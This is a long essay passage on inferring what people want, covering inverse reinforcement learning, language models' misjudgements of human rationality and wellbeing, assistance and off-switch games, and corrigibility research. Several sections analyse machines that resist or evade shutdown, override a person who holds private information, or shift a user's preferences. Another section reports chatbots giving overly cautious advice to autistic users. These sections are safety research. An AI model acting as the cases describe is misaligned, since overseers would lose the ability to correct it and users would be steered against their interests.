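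Someone who wanted to help the rational man might check the weather forecast for him. The perfectly mistaken man would be better off if someone forced him out into the rain and kept him indoors when the sun shone. Nothing would make any difference to the man of habit.

Watching for longer does not help, because the three men do the same thing in every state. Asking them does not settle it either, because speaking is also behaviour, and a man who always picks the worst option for himself could say that he likes dry walks.

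The proof shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly a machine can do when it doesn't know the person's reward function. Whatever it does for the person, there is some reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Observers assume that a neighbour is not perfectly mistaken, but nothing they have seen rules it out. Behaviour also leaves open what someone wants in more realistic cases. The smoker may enjoy smoking, he may be failing to stop, or he may smoke out of habit without much caring. A helper should buy him cigarettes in the first case, hide them in the second and leave him alone in the third. Keiko's return to people could likewise have been a preference or a habit.

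### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The explanation for the man of habit is very short, just a list of what he does and a reward of zero. The explanation for the rational man is the same list rewritten as rewards, plus an instruction to pick the highest. The explanation for the perfectly mistaken man is the rational man's with two minus signs added. No explanation can be much shorter than these, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

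A believable account of a real person is much longer, because it must state how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details, so a preference for simplicity favours the three unrealistic explanations over the true one. It also fails to separate the true explanation from its exact opposite, which is only two minus signs longer.

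The conclusion about opposites is proven for any reasonable programming language. The claim that a believable account must be long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how complex human biases are. A critic could invent a programming language in which the true account is short, but would have to know the true account first.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the proof, points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. In many fields this kind of ambiguity would not matter, and a forecaster, for example, can use either theory. But someone who wants to help has to know which is right, because the two theories may call for opposite actions.

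Yet people often agree about what others want and where they are going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which would rule out the perfectly mistaken man. Another might be that someone who regularly regrets an action was probably wrong to do it, which would help interpret the smoker's behavior.

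People differ on such assumptions. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore partly decides what the person is taken to want.

### Small errors in the model of choice

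A model of human choice could still be useful if it were nearly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examined the three most common models, including the Boltzmann model and one that assumes perfect choices. They consider all three wrong for humans, because the link between what people want and what they do is much more complex than these models assume. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that findings from psychology can make such models more accurate, but that none will ever be completely accurate.

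In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred goal exceeds a given limit. They concluded that very mild departures can produce very large errors.

In an invented example, a woman chooses her meals by pressing buttons, and one press in a hundred goes wrong. She prefers soup to salad by 7 units, and soup to a dish with nuts by 20 units, because nuts could kill her. A computer watches thousands of her choices and infers her preferences using the Boltzmann model with β = 1, without allowing for wrong presses. In both comparisons she gets the soup about 99 per cent of the time, so the computer infers gaps of about 4.5 and 4.6 units. It predicts her choices almost exactly, but it would treat the nuts as barely worse than the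 salad.

Skalse and Abate show how large the error can be, but not how large it usually is. In the example, the computer still ranks the three meals correctly. The error would start to matter if the computer relied on its estimate of how much better one meal is than another, for instance by accepting a small risk of nuts for a better chance of soup.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Some researchers have tried to infer people's biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 in which Owain Evans and colleagues looked for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can help explain the smoker's behavior. If he throws his cigarettes away every morning and buys more every evening, liking to smoke does not explain why he throws them away, but wanting to stop while giving too much weight to immediate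 rewards would explain both actions.

The program can detect only the biases that someone has specified in advance. A more flexible method, from 2019, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit how a biased agent behaves. The proof still applies, because the method has to assume that people are close to noisily rational, but this is a much weaker assumption than that their errors are purely random.

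Another approach is to train a model on a large amount of human behaviour and let it learn people's biases from the data. This works well on familiar tasks, and researchers have trained fairly simple models to predict people's choices between gambles. The approach has not carried over reliably to new tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur, a language model given extra training on human behaviour, on a task in which players gather clues before making a choice. Centaur scored close to chance and did not behave like the human players.

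### How rational language models expect people to be

Language models such as ChatGPT learn mainly from text. Nobody gives them an explicit formula for human choice, but they still have to predict and interpret what people do.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles that researchers had already given to human volunteers. A typical choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The rational benchmark was the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

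The volunteers' choices correlated with this benchmark at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict the share of people who chose each option, which is how the human choices were measured, instead of giving a single answer to each problem. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had done.

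In the reverse task, the models saw 47 decisions, such as a person choosing one sweet over two others, and judged how strongly each decision showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with that of human volunteers, or 0.87 when the items were electric shocks. People do not choose very rationally, but they interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, and the models did the same.

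The error is hard to notice. Readers usually find a model's account of someone else's motives convincing because they make the same assumption, so asking them whether the account sounds right is a poor check.

The five models date from 2024, and later ones are far more capable. Tests of newer models have mostly measured which gambles the models themselves take. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when it was worth more than the sure option and 3 per cent of the time when it was worth less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that most recent models are close to risk-neutral, although Claude Opus 5 strongly avoided risk in six of thirteen scenarios. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose more rationally.

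Rationality in a model's own choices is only indirect evidence, because a model that gambles perfectly could still predict that people will not. The direct evidence is more limited but points the same way. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models play the part of people in business experiments. In one forecasting task, the best response to the latest surprise was to ignore it. People moved their forecasts by about 59 per cent of the surprise, and the models moved theirs by less. *SimBench* (2025) asked 45 models to predict how people's answers would be spread across the options. The best model got about 40 per cent of the way from an even spread to the true one, and ten models did worse than an even spread.

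Models do not always overestimate human rationality. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, though often more rational in tasks about beliefs. In the two games studied in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models departed from ideal play in the same ways as people, but to a greater degree. The most useful next test would be to repeat Liu and colleagues' prediction task with current models.

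### Estimating life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested how well language models predict wellbeing itself, rather than choices between gambles. They used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes and living conditions. They gave four models a profile of each person, including details such as income, health, country and sense of freedom, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

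The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical regression. The largest gap between a model and the regression, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. The comparison somewhat favored the regression, which was fitted to the answers of about 51,000 people in the same survey, while the language models had none of those answers. But a language model that advises a stranger also has no such survey data.

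The pattern of the errors is more worrying than their average size:

- They were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who are the people most in need of help.
- The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education.
- They exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction.
- They made countries look too similar. After adjustment for personal circumstances, national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point.

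Healthy people make the same mistake when they imagine life on dialysis. The error about freedom matters especially for paternalism, because a system that underestimates how much people value control over their lives will also underestimate the harm it does by taking a decision away from them.

The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which supply less of the text that models learn from. Extra income goes with a bigger rise in satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both.

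Pataranutaporn and colleagues also argue that models follow associations between words and do not understand what makes a life go well. They gave the models made-up research papers that, for example, linked unicorn voices to high life satisfaction and dinosaur companions to low. Three of the four models then predicted intermediate life satisfaction for things in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person who believed the fake papers might reasonably guess the same.

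In an experiment described in the preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. The model had previously rated people in the four African countries tested as about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. With the new information, its estimates for them fell towards the true figures but didn't reach them. Its estimates for other regions also changed, although the new information wasn't about them. Correcting an error about one group can therefore create errors about another, so both need checking.

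All four models were small or are now old, and the current leading models may well do better. They would still need testing on the same groups, because a model that is accurate on average can make large errors about the least satisfied people.

### Advice for autistic users

People who ask a chatbot for advice sometimes mention that they are autistic, hoping for a more useful answer. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how this changes the advice. They wrote everyday dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people and collected 345,000 answers from six models, with and without the user mentioning autism.

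The largest changes were in advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 74.4 per cent of cases when the user mentioned autism and 15.5 per cent when they did not. Mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average across the six models. Most of the models also became more likely to recommend staying home from a date, avoiding a confrontation and sticking to familiar things.

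Different advice may suit an autistic user, who may find a noisy evening with colleagues more exhausting than others would. Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the advice to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about it. One appreciated not being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another. The study did not measure how anyone fared after following the advice.

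That disagreement is the best evidence against the models' approach, because if autistic people differ this much, the word "autistic" alone doesn't justify such a large shift towards staying at home. Several interviewees suggested describing particular traits and needs instead, and one suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism. Most interviewees would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic.

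In the interviews, some people assumed from the bare percentages that the models were being condescending, then softened when they read the reasons a model gave. Those reasons may have been good, but a fluent explanation would probably have reassured these people even if the reasons had been bad.

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, make the stronger claim that models believe more myths about autism than people do. They tested 178 people in Spain and three models on 28 true or false statements, and report error rates of 36.2 per cent for the people and 44.8 per cent for the models. But their figures for the individual statements imply that the people were wrong only about 24 per cent of the time. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is not good evidence either way.

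### What human writing adds

One could reply that an AI system trained on human writing has far more information about people than people have about lorises. People, unlike lorises, have written about their pains, regrets and ambitions at great length, and language models are trained on much of this writing. People can also say when they are unhappy with a model's advice.

The reply is right about basic needs. A language model is very unlikely to make a mistake about people as crude as giving rhinos salty water. Writing is also full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. These contain the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and that behaviour alone cannot supply. For example, training on thousands of accounts of trying to give up smoking gives a model good evidence that a man who smokes every evening may not simply be doing what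 he wants.

However, the assumptions include the errors that people make about one another. Liu and colleagues' models had learned to treat others as more rational than they are, and the wellbeing estimates exaggerated the effect of poor health. Much of the writing about disability is by people who are not disabled. Some people also write far less than others, or have others write about them. A model inferring what these people want is closer to the loris rescuer's position than its general knowledge suggests.

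Knowing people in general is also different from knowing one person. Keiko's keepers knew a great deal about killer whales, but they could not tell from this whether he could hunt. An AI system can try to learn about its particular user by observing them. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies someone's computer use over several days and infers the motives behind it. Raters scored the depth of its conclusions at 1.17 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. In a trial with 12 people, the help it proposed was significantly better at meeting their underlying needs.

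These results suggest that AI can learn useful things about individuals. But the deeper conclusions scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Zhao and colleagues give an example of why depth is risky. A user who spends the day on small administrative tasks may tend to take on too much, or may be putting off more important work. Their system chooses between these explanations by looking at what else the user does. This is sensible, but the smoker's case shows that further behaviour may also fit both explanations.

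People's stated reasons can help when their behaviour is ambiguous. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), adding people's stated reasons for their views on a product reduced the average error in predicting whether they intended to buy it by 28 per cent. The perfectly mistaken man could also give misleading reasons, but real people are not like him. This method cannot be used with a loris, which cannot give reasons.

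## Machines that are uncertain what people want and let them decide

A machine that cannot tell whether a smoker wants to keep smoking or quit can ask him before it does anything about his cigarettes. A programmer could add a rule that it must ask, but some researchers have tried to design machines for which asking is the best way to pursue their goal.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in a machine that watches people, infers their goals and adopts them. The obvious one is that a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring them coffee. The other is that people who do a task efficiently are often poor teachers. Someone who wants the robot to take over making coffee should show it where the spare coffee is, even though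 this would waste time if nobody were watching.

Their alternative is now called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world. The person's reward function determines the score for both, but only the person knows it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Both score better if the machine learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach it.

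In one of their examples, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and would probably make 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

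### The value of a veto

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this model to study when a machine would let someone stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose an intervention is worth +3 to the person with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. The machine's choices have these average values:

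- Acting alone gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2.
- Deferring to someone who always judges rightly gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she vetoes the harmful cases.
- Deferring to someone who errs at rate e gives 1.8 × (1 − e) − 1.6 × e, or 1.8 − 3.4e.

Deferring is better than acting alone until e reaches 1.6 ÷ 3.4, or about 47 per cent. The machine's own estimate is so uncertain that even someone who is right only slightly more often than a coin toss is worth asking.

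Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always judges rightly, a machine that serves her goals never does better by bypassing her than by letting her veto its plan. If the machine thinks the plan could help or harm, it does strictly better by letting her decide, even if it is highly confident that the plan is good. But the veto has to carry information about what she wants. If lightning might switch the machine off at random, the machine would do better to prevent that.

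A fixed error rate is a simplification. Their analysis uses the Boltzmann model, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. This assumption is generous, since the emergency staff who misjudged life with quadriplegia were wrong about something very important. The kind of error also matters. If the person approves everything, deferring is worth 0.2, the same as acting alone, and if they veto everything, it is worth 0. In this example, a careless veto holder mostly wastes the opportunity to prevent harm.

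Sometimes the machine should not offer people a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

### When the machine misjudges itself or the person

The argument for deferring depends on the machine's own estimates of its knowledge and the person's error rate. Suppose the true chance of benefit is still 60 per cent and the person errs 10 per cent of the time:

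| Machine's estimates | Expected value of acting | Expected value of deferring | Choice | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.2 | 1.46 | Defers | 1.46 |
| 95% chance of benefit | 2.65 | 2.55 | Acts | 0.2 |
| Person errs 50% of the time | 0.2 | 0.1 | Acts | 0.2 |

Either mistake leaves the person worse off by 1.26 on average. A machine that assigns a 95 per cent chance of benefit will defer only to someone whose error rate it estimates at less than about 7 per cent.

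The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the person errs half the time but the machine assumes she errs only 10 per cent of the time, it defers when it should act, and she loses just 0.1. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested overestimated how rationally people choose, so a machine with the same flaw might defer too readily, which would do little harm in this case.

Deferring loses more when the machine's judgement is better than the person's. If the chance of benefit is 95 per cent and the person errs 30 per cent of the time, deferring gives about 1.9 and acting gives 2.65. Making a machine uncertain about everything to keep it safe therefore has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that artificially added uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

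### The optimizer's curse

A machine that chooses among many actions can become overconfident even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option that looks best usually turns out worse than estimated.

Suppose a machine compares ten interventions that all do nothing, so each is worth 0. Its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The machine picks the intervention with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average. That average is 0.85 with three interventions and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, around 2 with 30, so the overestimate grows as the machine compares more interventions.

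Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The machine chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The machine therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, and its error on the best one averages zero.

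The curse weakens when one option really is much better than the others, because the machine is then likely to pick it for being better and not because its value was overestimated. It also weakens when the estimates share the same errors, since a shared error does not make one option look better than another.

This matters for deference because a machine that takes the 1.54 at face value will treat a veto as a mistake that loses a large benefit, even though the intervention does nothing.

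### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the machine would expect of such an intervention before studying it. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the true values of interventions and the errors in their estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then halves every estimate. On average, the best-looking of ten interventions appears to be worth about 2.2 but is really worth about 1.1, so halving its estimate removes the average overestimate.

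Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged but can affect whether the machine acts at all. The correction can also change which option ranks first when some estimates are more precise than others. With the same prior, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6. The machine should then choose the second intervention, which has the lower initial estimate but better evidence.

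How well the correction works depends on how accurate the prior is. If all ten interventions are truly worth 0 and the machine wrongly expects their values to vary with a standard deviation of 1, it cuts its estimate from 1.54 to 0.77, which is still too optimistic. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer, used in two papers that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) discusses, is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. If ten estimates differ no more than random error would explain, the analyst concludes that the true values are nearly equal and pulls the estimates close to their average.

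That average may still be wrong. A rescuer who overrates deep forest for every loris will not discover the mistake by comparing more forests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the full calculation is often too demanding for a computer.

Another failure occurs when the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The machine measures options worth more than 1 or less than −1 perfectly, but its estimates of the options in between have a standard error of 2. An estimate of 10 therefore almost certainly comes from a huge error on an option worth no more than 1. A machine that assumed the same average error for every option would lower the estimate only to about 2.7. It could correct the estimate with an accurate model of the errors, but it may have no way to learn one for an unfamiliar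 kind of intervention.

### Goals that the machine has left out

A machine can be unsure which of a thousand possible goals a person has and still leave out the right one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with simulated robots that decide whether to follow a person's orders. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it gets. If the person sometimes gives a bad order, a robot that infers her goals can do better, provided it has the right model of what she might want.

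When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the person from the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

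One safeguard has the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one. If too many are inexplicable, it keeps obeying. In tests, this helped when features were missing from the model and did no harm when none were. However, it can only catch omissions that affect the early orders. If a woman has a nut allergy and none of her first ten meals involves nuts, the robot has no sign that anything is missing.

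Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can entirely remove a machine's incentive to accept shutdown. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. In one machine in ten, someone has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the second group would gain 54. It therefore rates the risky action above the safe one for everybody, and no order or shutdown command changes that rating. The resulting loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases is enough to make the whole arrangement worse than having no machine.

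If the programmers instead build in a rule that the machine must obey shutdown commands, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any machine that ignores the order. But the faulty machine will take a route on which the switch doesn't work if it can find one.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, but accepts that some are more fragile than others. Carey's argument is stronger, because an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same calculation of what people want. He would prefer that the machine's obedience to shutdown commands depend only on one small part that programmers have checked carefully.

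Later researchers have tried to separate accepting correction from learning what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to serve a person's goals, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The paper offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate reward functions can keep a machine correctable in a version of the off-switch game.

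### Information that the person lacks

In the original off-switch game, the person knows what the machine's action is worth to her. In practice, people often don't know this, and the machine may have information they lack. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports Garber and colleagues' result that private information can lead a machine to resist shutdown even if it shares the person's goals.

Suppose the machine in the earlier example has a reliable test result that raises the chance of benefit to 95 per cent. The person has not seen the result and errs 20 per cent of the time. Acting alone has an expected value of 2.65 and deferring has one of 2.24, so a machine with accurate beliefs would override her, and on average she would be better off.

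One reply is that the machine should show her the result. If that cuts her error rate below about 7 per cent, deferring is best again, just as an interpreter could warn the man at Mill's bridge. This works only if there is time and she can understand the explanation, which may not be true with a very capable system. An observer also cannot tell a machine with excellent private evidence from an overconfident one, because both act alone. That is a good reason to make the machine wait even when it calculates that acting is better, and to accept the loss of some benefit.

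*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that the machine knows what the person has observed. Otherwise, it may assume that a justified shutdown command comes from the person's ignorance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that their result may not hold if the machine has another way to find out what the person wants. The machine may then do best to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of another source of this information as a third condition for deference, alongside a machine with accurate uncertainty and a person whose decisions are informative. A machine that can read years of its user's messages does not meet this third condition.

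### Help that changes what people want

A veto offers little protection if the machine can change the person who holds it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His reaction is worth −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. Over three or more rounds, a machine that adds up his reactions as they occur gets the highest total by converting him, and Bob would approve if asked afterwards.

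Judging everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent this. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the machine learned his wishes, it would keep supplying them forever. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served only a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise come to question.

Earlier cases also show why neither the old preferences nor the new ones always deserve priority. The choices of Dawkins's caged hens were better evidence of their welfare after they had tried the outdoor run, but an outsider should not trust the craving that Parfit's addictive drug creates. A machine that records only what someone wanted before and after cannot distinguish the two cases.

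Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either rewarded the machine for influencing people in ways they might object to or was so cautious that in many settings the machine could do nothing. The researchers remain fairly optimistic because people help each other acceptably without solving this problem.

One partial safeguard is to ask for consent before exerting the influence, while the person can still judge it by their existing values. Bob would have said no. But someone may also refuse an experience they would later be glad of, as the hens might have. A short trial that the person can easily end would be a reasonable compromise, though it would not be safe for anything addictive.

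### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, and that these preferences vary with the situation. Some values may also lack a common scale. A woman choosing between a career abroad and caring for her father may not have a hidden number for each, in which case a machine that infers such numbers would be inventing them.

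They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their point that much current training already resembles this. When annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers, they are mostly judging which one meets certain criteria, not reporting what a future user will want. But these criteria are fixed when the company collects the data, even though users and the world keep changing.

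A role can give a reason to ask permission even when there is no doubt. A good doctor asks for consent before an operation even if she is certain it will help. A machine that followed the same standard would defer even when it was too confident for the off-switch argument to work.

However, someone has to set the standards, and a profession's standards can be mistaken. Doctors followed the standards of their time while underestimating how well disabled people live. Following a role's standards also doesn't show whether the person ended up better off, so that still has to be measured.

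When a machine serves several people, their preferences cause a different problem. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people may have reason to mislead the machine about what they want. In the game they study, people reveal their preferences by choosing options for themselves. Anyone misleading the machine must therefore first accept a worse option, which makes lying less attractive.

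### Tests of assistance games

For years researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see. The assistant has to watch the player and work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses the blueprint shows.

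A standard training method failed because most blocks the untrained assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero instead trains one network to predict both the blueprint and the player's next moves, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. To give it a realistic simulated player to practise with, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and combined imitation of those people with planning. Simulated players that only tried to maximise their score built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly.

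In simulation, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitating a human expert, as in an early stage of chatbot training, saved only four or five actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

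This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about a complicated goal. It is much weaker evidence about welfare, because the player can see the blueprint on the screen and undo a misplaced block at once, and nobody has a comparable plan for their own good life. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task, but a simulated user would repeat the model's mistakes about people.

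A machine that infers goals in the usual way can fail at even a much simpler task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25 per cent. She puts a block at the side. In the robot's model, she would always do this if she wanted the first shape and would do it half the time if she wanted the second. The robot raises the probability of the first shape to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 per cent, and completes the second shape. Putting a block on top would not help her either, so she cannot prevent the mistake, even though the robot is uncertain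 and learns from her correctly by its own model.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she wanted the second shape, she could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side suggests that she wants the first. They prove that this works in one step for a limited class of games, and confirm it in the block task.

Milli and Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is safer for a robot to take people's actions literally, because it may not know whether they are trying to teach it. They support this with a proof and experiments with human data. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot looking for signals gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Both points can be true, because such a robot is easier to steer both on purpose and by accident. It therefore suits tasks where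 people can quickly see and reverse its mistakes.

### Keeping people's options open

Other methods are designed to leave people able to pursue many different goals, without guessing which ones they want. Researchers call this ability empowerment. Someone in a locked room has more of it if she has a key, even if she never chooses to leave.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing text and code. A language model estimates how predictable the next words are, and the assistant learns to fill in the longest stretch that is predictable enough, then stop. The assistant handles the routine parts and leaves the important decisions to the person. This division of labour is sensible, but a continuation that is predictable for most people may be wrong for an unusual user.

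*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an assistant that gives its user more control can take control away from someone else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective for AI that takes account of everyone's power to achieve a wide range of aims. The method does not require knowledge of anyone's actual goals, which may change and may not be clear from behaviour. But it still requires a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. This model is the "planner" in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, so the method avoids only half of the problem of inferring goals.

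Counting options can also mislead. The open sea gave Keiko far more places to go than his pen did, but he could make little use of them. A good measure has to count only the options a particular individual can use. Even then, more options are not always better. People marry, sell houses and take vows partly to close off alternatives, and an assistant that always tried to maximise their options would hinder them.

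Preserving options therefore makes more sense as a limit on what a machine may do without permission. The machine could tidy a man's files without asking but would need his consent to delete them. This limit resembles Katz's caution about irreversible interventions in nature.

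## Chatbots that act on a judgement of their users' wellbeing

When someone tells ChatGPT about a bereavement, it may switch to a different AI model from the one they selected, without asking them first. OpenAI began testing this in September 2025 because it thought some models would handle such conversations better. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so misjudging one user in a thousand would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

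### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. It seems to have assumed that users would welcome the upgrade. But some had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a people-pleasing style, and they protested strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), though only paying subscribers got the model back.

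OpenAI (2026) later said that these users had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's replies are. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

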